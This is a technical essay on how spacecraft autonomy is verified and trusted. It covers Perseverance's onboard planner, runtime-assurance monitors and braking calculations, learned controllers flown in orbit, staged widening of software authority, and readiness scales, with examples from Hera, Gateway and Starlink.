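Perseverance had driven a total of more than 45 kilometres by 11 October 2026, including the distance it covered before the planner took over, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026).

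In its first year, the planner added nearly 800 metres of driving, and as much as 75 metres to a single drive. It also improved measurements from SHERLOC, an instrument that analyses minerals and organic material, by heating the instrument more precisely. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, 96 percent of optional activities ran, adding about 7.7 percent to the activities operators had otherwise planned. Chien considers the extra energy left in the battery more valuable than these gains, because it lets the rover skip days it would have spent recharging.

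Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a paper's finding that the planner raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10 percent. That figure is compatible with the 7.7 percent, which covers only optional activities and leaves out the days saved. Because there is only one Perseverance, any such figure depends on an estimate of what operators would have achieved without the planner.

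Early on, about 20 percent of the saved energy was wasted because the battery was already near its charging limit. The planner can avoid overcharging by keeping the computer awake, but Waldram found that this drained the battery more than discarding the excess power would have. The planner met its specification by staying within the charging limit, so the problem was a gap in validation.

Gaines counted five anomaly reports from the first year that involved flaws in the planner's software. Two led to lost activities. In one, the planner failed to schedule an activity, partly because of a software flaw. In the other, operators activated a plan in an unusual way, through a relay orbiter, and a flaw made the rover reject the plan.

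Waldram counts more broadly, finding 25 reports related to the new system as a whole out of 159 for the mission between October 2023 and March 2025. Far more of these problems were caught on the ground than on Mars. Of six reports about failed activities, Waldram attributes more than half to faulty heating information from the ground team. Only one and a half are attributed to the planner's own software, counting a shared cause as half. Verifying the planner before launch or deployment can't prevent errors in the information it receives, because operators send new data with every plan. The Hitomi and Mars Global Surveyor accidents also began with bad data from the ground.

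None of these problems led to the loss of the rover. If the plans are independent and resemble future ones, 400 plans without such a loss show with 95 percent confidence that the loss rate is below about one in 130 plans. That would be a weak guarantee for a rover worth billions of dollars. The record also reflects the fault monitors and operators around the planner, so it can't show how safe the planner would be without them.

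### What a first mission could reuse

Unlike a mission to an unfamiliar place, Perseverance's team had hundreds of real plans to convert into tests, measured temperatures and activity times, experienced operators, and a proven older system to return to. The project originally aimed to start using the planner 90 days after landing. On that schedule, the engineers would have had less than a fifth as many sols of data and would probably have needed the random tests they later dropped.

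Much of the method doesn't depend on past operations. A new mission could choose a scheduler simple enough that engineers can prove it finishes, leave out features whose benefits don't justify the work of verifying them, and keep fault protection separate. It could write tests such as the dependency test before launch, because their correct results follow from the requirements, not from conditions on another world. It could build an accurate simulator of the flight software early, which Hazelrig and colleagues consider essential for onboard autonomy.

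Other missions may be able to reuse part of the software. Gaines notes that the planner shares its code for projecting power and battery charge with MEXEC, a planning system intended for small lunar rovers. Tests of that code are useful evidence for another mission, but they don't show that its figures for a different battery or a colder surface are correct.

Those figures are the hardest part to replace. Chien describes trials on a glacier for a proposed lander on Jupiter's moon Europa. Such trials can test how a planner handles uncertain results, but they can't reproduce Europa's temperatures, gravity or radiation. Engineers would need to vary these conditions at random in simulation, over wider ranges than they expect, and look for combinations that make both the planner and the fault protection fail.

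A long mission could still start with fixed sequences, as Perseverance did, and collect its own flight data as evidence for its planner. A battery-powered lander that lasted 30 days would not have time for this. Ten days of fixed sequences would use a third of its life and provide only ten days of data, so nearly all the evidence for its planner would have to be gathered before launch.

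## Can an onboard monitor do the job of ground approval?

When a spacecraft can't wait for reviewers on Earth, it needs another way to stop bad decisions before they take effect. One candidate is runtime assurance, in which a simple onboard program monitors a more complex controller and overrides any command that would put the spacecraft in danger. If the sensors are right and the spacecraft has a safe fallback, the monitor can take over the safety check in ground approval, but it can't assess whether an action is a good idea.

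### A proposal, a check and a fallback

Runtime assurance divides the work between a complex controller and a simple one. The complex controller, which may be a planner, a neural network or even a person, proposes a command. The simple one performs a fallback, a simple manoeuvre that engineers have verified thoroughly, such as braking or turning to face the Sun. A monitor predicts whether the fallback could still keep the spacecraft safe after the proposed command. If so, the monitor passes the command on; otherwise, a switch gives control to the fallback at once.

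The monitor has to look ahead because a spacecraft can be beyond saving before it has broken any safety rule. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can't brake in time. The tutorial uses the term "safe set" for the states from which a controller can keep obeying the safety rules indefinitely, and the monitor must act before the spacecraft leaves that set.

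The tutorial also describes a rescue in which the complex controller was a human. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 fighter, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed twice for the student to recover before the F-16's automatic system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

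Such systems usually follow the Simplex architecture, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi developed for industrial control in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995). Crenshaw (2008) credits Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" with the general principle of switching between a complex, high-performance controller and a simple, high-assurance one. Switching gives the system the features of the complex controller and the safety of the simple one.

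*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes safe mode, which spacecraft already have, as a rudimentary form of runtime assurance. Their programme at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, known as STARS, developed gentler interventions that keep a spacecraft safe without halting its mission.

### When to brake

Suppose a spacecraft is approaching a satellite at 0.5 metres per second, and its thrusters can slow it by 0.01 metres per second every second. The monitor and thrusters take two seconds to react, and engineers want to stop at least five metres short. If *v* is the speed, *a* the braking, *t* the reaction time and *m* the margin, the spacecraft must start to react at a distance of

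*d* = *v*<sup>2</sup>/(2*a*) + *vt* + *m*.

Braking takes 0.25/0.02 = 12.5 metres. The spacecraft travels another metre while it reacts, and the margin adds five, so the monitor must act while at least 18.5 metres remain. If the spacecraft had to wait ten minutes for permission to brake, it would travel 300 metres while waiting, so it would have to ask while at least 317.5 metres remained.

| Approach speed | Braking distance | Onboard monitor must act by | Must ask by, with a 10-minute delay |
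|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0.5 m | 5.7 m | 65.5 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 12.5 m | 18.5 m | 317.5 m |
| 1 m/s | 50 m | 57 m | 655 m |

Operators could reduce the danger of delay by making the spacecraft stop at 320 metres until they gave it permission to continue, which would let them study the approach for as long as they liked. But if a thruster stuck or the satellite began to tumble during the last 300 metres, they could not respond in time. A careful mission might well use both ground approval before the final approach and an onboard monitor to respond to failures during it.

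The monitor must check the command as well as the present speed and distance. If the complex controller were accelerating the spacecraft towards the satellite at 0.01 metres per second squared during the two-second reaction time, the spacecraft would reach 0.52 metres per second before braking began. The monitor would then have to act before the spacecraft came within about 19.5 metres of the satellite.

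Stopping isn't always a lasting fallback, because two spacecraft on slightly different orbits drift relative to each other. STARS also studied fallbacks that guide a spacecraft onto a closed ellipse around its target. The spacecraft can circle there without using fuel or colliding, which gives operators time to decide what to do next.

### What engineers still have to prove

An onboard monitor makes verification easier because most of the safety proof no longer depends on the complex controller. The braking monitor uses only distance, speed and the proposed acceleration. For a fixed acceleration, testing distances up to 100 metres in 10-centimetre steps and speeds up to one metre per second in steps of one centimetre per second involves about 100,000 combinations. A computer could test all of them in minutes, whereas the planner in an earlier example had 577 billion possible paths. Engineers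 can also prove the braking formula with algebra.

The proof also holds when programmers change the complex controller, as long as the monitor and fallback stay the same. That could save a lot of work on a mission that updates its planner in flight.

However, the project must verify the monitor, the fallback and the switch together. Suppose a thruster failure halves the braking force in the example. The spacecraft then needs 25 metres to brake instead of 12.5, so it hits the satellite at about 0.27 metres per second even if the monitor acts exactly on time. The five-metre margin can absorb the loss of only a little over a quarter of the braking force.

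The switch can fail just as easily. If the planner and monitor share a processor and a runaway calculation delays the monitor by 20 seconds, the spacecraft travels ten metres before it starts to brake. With that delay, it needs 22.5 metres to stop but has only 18.5. The monitor therefore needs guaranteed processor time or its own computer.

A fallback can be the most dangerous part of the system, as Hitomi's safe mode was after operators uploaded the wrong thruster settings. Engineers must test a fallback with the settings actually on board, and retest it whenever those settings change.

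The mathematics also describes a model of the spacecraft, and Hobbs and colleagues warn in their tutorial that its guarantees don't hold if the real system differs significantly from the model. Similarly, Lin and Logsdon write of learned software that evidence about a model can't automatically be extended to the whole autonomous system. The tutorial recommends runtime assurance in addition to some confidence in the complex controller, not as a substitute for it. If the controller proposes dangerous commands every hour, the mission depends on the monitor working every time.

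### Correcting a command

A monitor that can only brake would prevent the spacecraft from docking, because it would stop every approach five metres from the satellite. Many recent designs instead use a filter, which changes an unsafe command as little as possible. On the same approach, a filter could allow speeds of up to 0.43 metres per second at 15 metres and 0.30 at ten metres. The last five metres would need a separate rule, since docking requires contact.

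One way to build a filter is to calculate how much distance the spacecraft has to spare:

*h* = *d* − 5 − 2*v* − *v*<sup>2</sup>/0.02.

The spacecraft is within its safe limits while *h*, which engineers call a control barrier function, is zero or more. The filter restricts how quickly *h* may shrink, for example to a tenth of its value per second. Under that rule, *h* may fall by one metre per second with ten metres to spare, by ten centimetres per second with one metre to spare, and not at all at zero. The filter picks the permitted command closest to the original proposal.

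STARS combined 14 safety constraints, including ones on collisions, temperature, battery charge and pointing sensors near the Sun. It used filters for most of them and a switch for those that don't fit the filters' mathematics, such as a limit on total fuel use. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a blend of the two methods, tested on an F-16. The pilot's or computer's commands apply when the aircraft is well within its safe limits, and the backup controller gradually takes over as the aircraft nears them.

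In *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations*, Meinert, Stadler and colleagues (2026) applied filters to a harder task, in which a spacecraft with a robotic arm catches a tumbling satellite. They turned European Space Agency guidelines into separate filters for the spacecraft's movement, its pointing and its arm. Moving the arm also turns the spacecraft, so each filter takes account of the commands that earlier filters have approved. In randomised simulations, the spacecraft operated safely with the satellite tumbling at various speeds. These simulations are good evidence for the design, but they can't reveal a fault in a real arm or thruster.

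### Learned controllers in orbit

A controller trained by reinforcement learning improves by trial and error, usually over thousands or millions of simulations. It is the hardest kind to verify because engineers choose the goal and the training conditions but don't write the rules it follows. The controller is a neural network, and reviewers can't read the many numbers that determine its behaviour as they would read a written rule such as "brake at 18.5 metres". It may also behave badly in conditions that the training did not cover.

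Engineers can sometimes prove directly how such a network will behave. The STARS team and researchers at Stanford proved that one network would always dock a spacecraft from anywhere within a limited region and would never let it hit its target too fast. But that network moved the spacecraft in only two dimensions under simple laws of motion. For anything more complex, a monitor is more practical because engineers can use one without knowing how the network reaches its decisions.

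The STARS researchers found that a network trained together with its monitor could come to depend on the monitor to rescue it from risky situations, unless the training penalised it for each intervention. A dependent network's record with the monitor on would be a poor guide to its behaviour if the monitor failed. An evaluator should therefore also simulate the network alone and count how often it needs rescuing.

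Since May 2025, several teams have tried AI controllers in space. Three of these tests used quite different safeguards.

| | Astrobee | InnoCube | NOVI satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 May 2025 | October to December 2025 | Announced 24 August 2026 |
| What the software controlled | Movement and rotation of a small robot inside the International Space Station | Rotation of a small satellite | Imaging, pointing and battery use |
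| Duration | About seven minutes | Up to 15 minutes at a time | 24 hours |
| Safeguard | Limit on position error | Limits on rotation, wheel speed, torque and time | Onboard simulation of commands |
| Fallback | The robot's usual controller | Controller off, satellite drifts | Not published |
| Interventions | One | None | Not published |

The Astrobee test is the only one of the three with a known intervention. In the experiment, named APIARY, a network trained at the US Naval Research Laboratory controlled the robot, a cube about 30 centimetres wide that flies using fans (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025). The robot undocked, made several turns and flew in a straight line. During the first attempt to dock again, the position error exceeded its limit, so the onboard software switched to Astrobee's usual controller, which held the robot in place. An operator then started a second attempt,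 and the network docked the robot while the communication link was down.

The method succeeded, but under forgiving conditions. Astrobee could hover safely in the station's air, and its fallback, the robot's usual controller, was already better than the network, which drifted and turned more than necessary in ground tests and in flight. The researchers could not establish why the first docking failed, but suspected an error in the robot's estimate of its own position. The fallback relies on the same estimate, so a larger error might have affected it too.

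Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, trained a small network entirely in simulation to control the three reaction wheels of InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite from the universities of Würzburg and Berlin. In orbit on 30 October 2025, the network turned InnoCube to within one degree of its target in 114 seconds and held it there for more than four and a half minutes. In two sessions that December, a retrained version made 13 turns and reached the same accuracy every time. InnoCube's usual controller reached it in only five of 13 comparable turns, but engineers had designed that controller for much less accurate pointing.

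A monitor called the Safety Cage ran separately from the network and would have shut the controller off if the satellite had rotated faster than 20 degrees per second. Other limits applied to the wheels' speed and torque, and no experiment could last more than 15 minutes. Shutting the controller off is a safe fallback for InnoCube because the solar panels on its four long sides can collect enough power even while it tumbles. A large satellite with one pair of panels might soon run short of power if it tumbled.

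The wheel limits gave some protection even against a faulty rotation sensor. The satellite's published dimensions and mass distribution imply that a wheel accelerating from rest to its limit could turn InnoCube at no more than about 12 degrees per second around two of its axes, and about 24 around the third, where the satellite is easier to turn. The higher rate slightly exceeds the rotation limit, but the satellite could not have kept speeding up indefinitely.

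The Safety Cage never had to intervene during the flights, which is good evidence that the network could cope with real hardware, including wheels that sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after being switched on. It also means the flights did not test how well the cage would stop a dangerous turn. Djebko and colleagues want formal verification to complement the cage.

The third test gave the software a broader task. According to Shield AI (2026), its Hivemind software ran on a satellite owned by NOVI Space and led a group of six satellites, five of them virtual. Hivemind balanced requests for images against battery charge, pointing and the satellites' health. Over 24 hours, the real satellite carried out 189 of its commands, or about one every eight minutes. Each was approved by SAFE, software from the simulation company Sedaro. In a second experiment, SAFE and Sedaro's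 simulators raised the rate at which the satellite initiated contact through the Iridium network by eight percentage points.

SAFE comes closer to ground approval than a fixed limit does. Sedaro describes it as an autonomy framework powered by a spacecraft simulator, so it can predict how a command will affect several parts of the satellite. But a simulator is much harder to verify than a braking rule, and if its battery model is wrong, SAFE may approve a plan that drains the battery.

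The 189 approvals are also weak evidence of how well SAFE catches errors, because Shield AI did not publish the number of rejections. A program that approved everything could have produced the same figure. The announcement credits NOVI's operators with verification and validation, so it is unclear how much people contributed. A project could measure how many bad commands SAFE stops by planting known ones in a simulated run, as it might do to test human reviewers.

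### Wrong data and missing fallbacks

A monitor can't correct an error it shares with the controller. If the distance sensor in the braking example reads ten metres too high, the monitor acts when the satellite is only 8.5 metres away, and the spacecraft hits it at about 0.32 metres per second, even though the formula, the code and the thrusters all worked as intended. A monitor that relied on Hitomi's false rotation or Schiaparelli's false altitude would have been wrong too.

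The European requirement for independent failure detection addresses this weakness. A separate laser rangefinder could reveal the error in the example if the monitor used its readings directly. If the two sensors disagreed, the monitor could use the shorter distance.

Engineers can also make the monitor allow for uncertainty. If the distance estimate could be wrong by ten metres, the monitor can act at 28.5 metres instead of 18.5. This is safer but stops more approaches that would have gone well. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) cites earlier work in which better estimates of a system's state allowed its safety filter to be less restrictive. A better sensor can therefore give the complex controller more freedom without any change to the controller.

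Sometimes a monitor has no safe fallback. A lander in its final descent can't wait for help, because hovering burns fuel that it needs for landing. Its only fallback may be another way of landing, which engineers would have to verify as thoroughly as the main one. The Schiaparelli lander had no such backup. A spacecraft entering orbit around a planet has a similar problem, since shutting down the engine to protect it may send the spacecraft past the planet. In these cases the complex controller needs strong verification of its own, because the monitor can only switch from one risky option to another.

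### Needless interventions

A monitor that intervenes too readily can end a mission by itself. If a lander's battery lasts 30 days and a monitor checks the lander once a second, it will make about 2.6 million checks. If one check in a million raises a false alarm, there will be two or three false alarms on average. If recovering from each takes three days, the lander will lose about a quarter of its mission.

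Requiring three bad readings in a row would eliminate nearly all false alarms from random noise, but the monitor would react two seconds later. So on the approach to the satellite, it would have to start counting bad readings a metre further away.

Isolated bad readings do occur in flight. On 15 December 2025, the measured speed of one of InnoCube's wheels jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute, although the satellite's motion did not change. The limit for that wheel was 700 revolutions per minute, so if it had been turning at more than 515, a monitor that reacted to a single reading could have shut down a controller that was working properly.

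Monitors can also be too cautious even when all their data are right. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a comparison of three methods, finds that they often check whether the backup manoeuvre would work rather than whether the original plan would stay safe. Suppose a spacecraft is due to turn away from the satellite at 15 metres. Its route may be safe, but a monitor whose only fallback is braking will still intervene at 18.5 metres. Adding the turn as a second fallback would solve the problem, but engineers would then have to verify the turn as well.

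The monitor's position in the software also affects how it intervenes. In their study of incremental testing, Hobbs and colleagues explain that a monitor that can change only a spacecraft's waypoints tends to intervene more often than necessary. One with access to the thrusters or wheels can make smaller corrections. A company that buys its planner and control system from different suppliers may not be able to give the monitor that access.

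### Safe but useless plans

Even a perfect safety monitor would approve a safe plan that achieves nothing. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) tested a learned docking controller with a filter that kept the spacecraft out of a forbidden zone around its target. The paper calls the filter "a soft assurance, not a guarantee", because a poor controller could still miss the dock. Reviewers on Earth might reject its plan as a waste of fuel, but the filter would not intervene while the spacecraft stayed outside the zone.

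A recent experiment in orbit shows how long a spacecraft can perform poorly without obvious danger. Lupu, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Orbit*, trained an image-recognition network on board a small satellite and used it to point the satellite at the Moon. The program crashed in the first of seven attempts. In several later attempts, the satellite repeatedly swung past the Moon, partly because a control parameter mistakenly set to 2 doubled each correction, so that if the Moon appeared ten pixels from the centre of the image, the software commanded a turn of 20 pixels. After the team changed this setting and the camera's timing, the last two attempts kept the average error below 14 pixels over the first three minutes, compared with at least 168 in the earlier attempts that produced results. A monitor that checked only the speed of rotation might have let every attempt continue.

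Some newer monitors are designed to predict performance. The learned controller that Hobbs and colleagues tested in orbit had to keep its sensor within 30 degrees of the target and away from the Sun. About 1,250 seconds into one test, it turned the sensor more than 30 degrees from the target to avoid the Sun. A separate statistical model, which the team had fitted to simulations, began to predict this lapse about 350 seconds earlier. That could give an onboard planner time to choose another target. This is only one example, though, and the team has not yet published how the satellite's safety filters performed.

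*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) goes further and checks whether a command leaves a car able to finish its task, which means reaching its checkpoints, avoiding restricted areas and staying within its remaining budget. A spacecraft could use a similar rule to reject a manoeuvre that is safe in itself but would leave too little fuel to enter orbit later.

Engineers can write such a rule only when they can state the goal in advance. A monitor can calculate whether a rover has enough energy to visit either of two rocks, but it can't detect that something scientists learned yesterday has made one of them more interesting. People still make that choice when they select Perseverance's activities.

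## How is authority widened in steps, and what gives people grounds to trust it?

While a planner is advising or running in parallel, its record covers only the situations its operators allowed to arise, so its error rate may change once it can act.

Suppose the battery planner is wrong once in 1,000 decisions while battery B is in reserve, but once in 20 when the spacecraft has no spare. While the planner only advises, cautious operators let the spacecraft run without a spare for only one decision in 1,000. Once the planner has authority, it switches batteries sooner, and one decision in ten is made without a spare. Its overall error rate rises from about one in 950 to about one in 170, although the software is unchanged. A record of 3,000 advisory decisions would include about three made without a spare, which gives only a 14 percent chance of seeing even one error under that condition.

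Advisory use shows how often the planner raises false alarms, whether its diagnoses are right and whether operators understand its messages, but evidence about the effects of its actions has to come from elsewhere, such as closed-loop simulation. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to collect some of this evidence in orbit. Two satellites fly 50 kilometres apart while their software works as if they were one kilometre apart. They fire their thrusters and the software must respond to the resulting motion, but a mistake can't make them collide. The method can't fully test the sensors that must measure the real distance at close range, so it might have missed the fault that left DART without distance measurements.

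### Four steps, and reasons to go back

After a period of parallel running, a project can widen the software's authority in stages. For the battery planner, they might be:

| Step | What the planner may do | Evidence needed to begin | Reasons to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited trial | Switch batteries during one contact, with both batteries healthy | Good proposals in advisory use, closed-loop tests, and a working command to disable the planner | An action that operators can't explain |
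| Reversible actions | Switch batteries or turn off the radar at any time | Trials in which each action had the predicted effect and operators could undo it | More needless switches than the mission can afford |
| Veto window | Announce a permanent change, such as disconnecting a cell, and make it 12 hours later unless operators object | Tests in which operators received the announcements and stopped planted errors | Missed announcements, or planted errors that get through |
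| Wider authority | Make permanent changes at once for named urgent faults | The record so far, plus simulations of rare faults and of long periods without contact | A change in the software, the hardware or the conditions |

An action, such as switching batteries, is reversible only if the spacecraft can survive a wrong choice until operators can undo it at the next contact. Before the second step, engineers should check that the worst wrong switch would leave enough power to last through the longest expected gap in contact.

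A veto window avoids some of the delay of ground approval but gives weaker protection. If operators see 80 percent of the announcements in time and stop 95 percent of the hazardous actions they see, they stop 76 percent of all hazardous actions. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions with one hazardous decision expected, the expected number of harmful acts would be 0.24, compared with 0.05 under full approval and 1 with no review.

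The project also has to decide what the planner does when it receives no reply. If it proceeds by default, a broken receiver disables the veto. For a change that can wait, the planner could start the 12 hours only after operators confirm that they have received the announcement. For an urgent fault, it may have to proceed without that confirmation, in which case the veto provides no protection during a gap in contact.

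A run of successes is easy to overrate when deciding whether to widen authority. Software that fails on average once in 50 actions has a 36 percent chance of completing 50 without a failure. That risk may be acceptable if a failure would mean losing a day of observations, but not if it could mean losing the spacecraft. A strict rule for withdrawing authority, however, can penalize reliable software. If one failure in 50 actions ends the step, a planner with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 still has about a 5 percent chance of losing its authority.

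It is better to decide whether to return to an earlier step by looking at the cause of the error. A needless switch within the expected rate of false alarms is no reason to go back, but a mistyped limit is, at least until engineers have corrected it and checked the other limits. Software changes can also be a reason. On a machine learning scale that Hobbs and colleagues summarise, a system returns from Level 9 to Level 7 after any change prompted by monitoring or user feedback.

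NASA took several years to extend authority for a much less dangerous function. AEGIS, a program that selects rocks for a rover's instruments to examine, was first sent to the Opportunity rover in December 2009, almost six years after the rover landed on Mars. The team let AEGIS carry out more and more of the steps in planning an observation before letting it make one. Curiosity has used AEGIS routinely since May 2016, and Perseverance's main mission included it. The worst likely result of a bad choice was a wasted observation, so the team could accept mistakes on Mars and learn from them. Perseverance's later planner controlled far more, so its trials began with dummy activities to limit the harm a mistake could do.

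### Hera's early start

Hera, a European spacecraft launched in October 2024, is studying the asteroid Didymos and its small moon Dimorphos, which a NASA spacecraft deliberately struck in 2022. *Design, Development, Validation and Verification of the HERA GNC subsystem* (Palomino Aguado, Pellacani and colleagues, 2023) sets out a planned autonomy level for each phase of the mission, using the European E levels.

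| Phase | Approximate distance | Planned authority |
|---|---|---|
| Early survey | 30 km | Follow the ground's plan (E2) |
| Detailed survey | 10 km | Choose where to point (E3) |
| Close observation | Down to 4 km | Choose where to point (E3) |
| Experimental flybys | Down to 1 km | Choose where to point and correct its own course (E3) |
| Final landing | Surface | Follow the ground's plan (E2) |

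It makes sense to let Hera control its pointing before its thrusters, because a pointing error loses pictures, while a bad thruster firing near an asteroid could lose the spacecraft. During the detailed survey, Hera was to fly along paths that would carry it safely past the asteroids even if it did nothing. Under the plan, it would also lose authority again for the landing.

Hera's authority to avoid a collision has limits too. The guidance software can detect the danger and recommend an escape manoeuvre, but the spacecraft's main fault-management software decides whether to make it, because only it has information about every subsystem. The manoeuvre's direction is preset towards the Sun, and operators can adjust its size. Engineers therefore verify one manoeuvre instead of every escape route a planner might generate.

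In the end, Hera received its authority early. ESA's *Cruise control* (2026) reports that validating the autonomous functions took more than a year and a half and 50 days of ground tests, and that the team uploaded the software in July 2026. The team had also tried parts of it in flight, tracking the Earth and the Moon soon after launch and surface features during a Mars flyby in March 2025. ESA's *Hera asteroid mission tested self driving technique at Mars* explains why the Mars test mattered. At less than two kilometres, Dimorphos fills the camera's view, and the software has to navigate by individual boulders and craters, which the Earth and Moon test had not covered.

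GMV, which leads development of Hera's guidance system, says these flight tests gave ESA the confidence to use autonomous navigation from the start of operations at the asteroids, several months ahead of schedule. ESA's *Deep space first* reports that Hera has fired its thrusters to change course without supervision from Earth, a first for a European deep-space mission.

The flight tests are good evidence that the software can track a target in real images, but weaker evidence about manoeuvring near Didymos, because Mars has no close equivalent of a tumbling moon 151 metres wide. GMV also reports that hundreds of previously unknown boulders surround the two asteroids. The original plan allowed eight weeks to survey the asteroids from a distance before Hera took over even its own pointing. Starting autonomous operations earlier leaves less time to find such hazards beforehand, so more depends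 on the ground simulations and the escape manoeuvre.

### Separate scales for readiness and trust

ESA's decision rested on both the state of the software and people's confidence in it. Hobbs and colleagues grade these separately, on two nine-level scales. The autonomy scale covers how well engineers have tested the software, how realistic the test setting was, how complete the code is and how well operators can work with it. The trust scale records who finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable, starting with its designer. The next table shows both scales, using the paper's example of a learned controller for docking two spacecraft.

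| Level | Autonomy readiness in the docking example | Trust readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company has a concept for the controller | The designer accepts the concept |
| 2 | It works in simple simulations that treat the spacecraft as a point | The designer understands how it performs |
| 3 | A prototype works in three dimensions, and engineers compare safety monitors for it | A tester accepts and understands it |
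| 4 | Detailed simulations include contact between the spacecraft | A tester does so in varied conditions, including ones likely to cause errors |
| 5 | It runs in real time on stand-ins for the spacecraft on Earth | An operator accepts and understands it in simulation |
| 6 | It runs on the actual hardware, with normal and abnormal inputs | An operator does so in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A satellite in orbit practises with a simulated partner | An operator does so in the operational environment |
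| 8 | Two real satellites dock in stages | An operator does so in varied conditions |
| 9 | It has succeeded on missions for several programmes | The whole community of operators accepts and understands it |

A controller's readiness and trust levels can differ. If a controller is at readiness 4 and trust 8, its operators rely on software that engineers have tried in only a few scenarios. At readiness 8 and trust 3, operators may refuse to use a controller that works. Hobbs and colleagues call the first case over-confidence and the second under-confidence.

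High trust in software doesn't show that the software is trustworthy. The paper cites research in which people initially expected automation to be perfect and lost trust quickly after any error. One pilot thought that a single mistake would probably make pilots switch a system off. Other research found that people with very high workloads tend to rely on an automated assistant even if they don't trust it. A project therefore can't infer from how often operators accept the software's decisions that they trust it or that it is trustworthy.

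The scales also omit authority. Hobbs and colleagues adopt a definition of trustworthiness that depends on "the extent of the authority" a system has and on what its actions could cause. By that definition, a docking controller may be trustworthy when it needs permission to act but not when it acts alone. At Level 8 the controller still needs permission before each phase of the approach, and the description of Level 9 doesn't specify whether it still does. A project using the scales should record the controller's authority next to its two levels, perhaps giving one pair of levels for braking and a lower pair for the final contact.

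Some of the wording also needs correcting. Level 6 requires code that meets every flight standard, but Level 7 requires only "early prototypes", repeating a sentence from Level 3. The authors offered the scales as a starting point for discussion and asked for reports from people who had tried them.

### Authority that depends on who is aboard

On a space station that is crewed only some of the time, the control system's authority must be able to narrow as well as widen. The Vehicle System Manager for NASA's lunar station, Gateway, is designed to coordinate the station's modules and subsystems. Dabney, Rajagopal and Badger explain in *Adding a Verification View for Autonomous Real-Time Architecture* that the manager must pursue the mission's objectives by itself when nobody is aboard and contact with Earth is intermittent. When a crew is aboard or the ground is in contact, it must also offer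 lower levels of autonomy, down to manual control by the crew.

Each level and each change between levels needs testing. A system with four levels has 12 possible changes from one to another. For example, astronauts might take manual control of a heater and leave the station without handing it back. If the manager treats the heater as still under manual control, nobody is controlling it. Tests that covered crewed and uncrewed operation separately would miss this fault.

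Gateway's partners were to supply different modules, so for most of development the manager's developers could test it only with simplified versions of the modules' software. The full versions would come together in formal tests near the end, when faults are expensive to fix. The contracts between Gateway's components reduce the risk of finding faults that late, but only if the finished modules meet them.

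Dabney and colleagues write that projects traditionally treat verification as complete once a system is certified for flight. They wanted verification of Gateway's manager to continue for the life of the system, with onboard checks for software that breaks a requirement or is heading towards breaking one. A checker built into the manager could read all its internal data but might disturb the manager. One that reads only the traffic on the hardware's data links has less information but can run on a separate processor. The paper describes methods and plans, so it offers no evidence of how well the manager would handle a real change of crew.

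### Predicting and explaining what the planner does

With a fixed sequence, operators can predict the spacecraft's state at each moment and compare the prediction with telemetry. A close match is good evidence that the spacecraft is working properly. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) reports a two-year JPL study of how this work has to change when the planner is on board. A slightly colder morning may lead the planner to choose very different activities from those operators expected, and its choice can be just as correct.

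The planner can also mask a fault by compensating for it. If a battery is losing capacity, the planner may drop an observation each day and keep every measurement within its limits. Operators then see a spacecraft that appears healthy but makes fewer observations.

JPL's proposed workflow begins before the goals leave Earth:

1. Scientists and engineers enter their goals and priorities in a form the onboard planner can use.
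2. Software simulates many ways the plan might turn out, with different conditions and activity times.
3. The tools suggest changes, for example where two goals conflict, and people revise the goals and run the simulations again.
4. After the spacecraft has carried out the plan, an "inference engine" uses the telemetry, the science data and the original goals to reconstruct what the planner probably did and what state the spacecraft was in.
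5. Operators compare this reconstruction with the simulated outcomes and examine why the planner chose each task when it did.

Comparing a spacecraft's performance with simulations can reveal a problem even when the planner has broken no rule. Suppose a spacecraft has six observations to make each day and completes at least five in 98 percent of the simulations. Completing only four on one day would be unusual but within the predictions. If the days are independent, the chance of completing four or fewer on three days in a row is about eight in a million, so if that happened, either the spacecraft has a problem or the simulation is wrong.

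An explanation can accurately show why the planner made a decision without showing that its data was wrong. If a temperature sensor reads too low, the explanation may show that the planner delayed a drive so the motors could be warmed, when they were already warm. Operators may then trust the decision more, when they should be checking the sensor. Explanations are more useful if the tools also compare the planner's inputs with independent measurements.

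The tools also free up experienced staff. Perseverance had an extra specialist in the control room at first, which is practical for one rover but not for thousands of satellites.

### Starlink's collision avoidance

SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which provide internet access from low Earth orbit, avoid other objects without a person approving each manoeuvre. In a report to the US Federal Communications Commission, SpaceX (2026) states that a satellite moves if the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million. The usual industry threshold is 1 in 10,000, about 330 times higher. Some manoeuvres also depend on how close the other object will pass.

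Between 1 December 2025 and 31 May 2026, the first generation of satellites made 65,137 manoeuvres and the second generation made 142,015. Together they made 207,152, or one every 76 seconds on average. Having a person review each one for ten minutes would take about 24 eight-hour shifts a day.

The system SpaceX calls "onboard" depends on information from outside each satellite. SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes how the company collects observations from nearly 30,000 star trackers on its satellites and combines them into orbit predictions for the objects they detect. A separate platform then looks for close approaches and sends warnings to the satellites concerned. The satellite appears to plan and carry out the manoeuvre after receiving a warning, while people set the threshold in advance. Neither document fully explains how the work is divided, but they describe acting autonomy with narrow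 authority.

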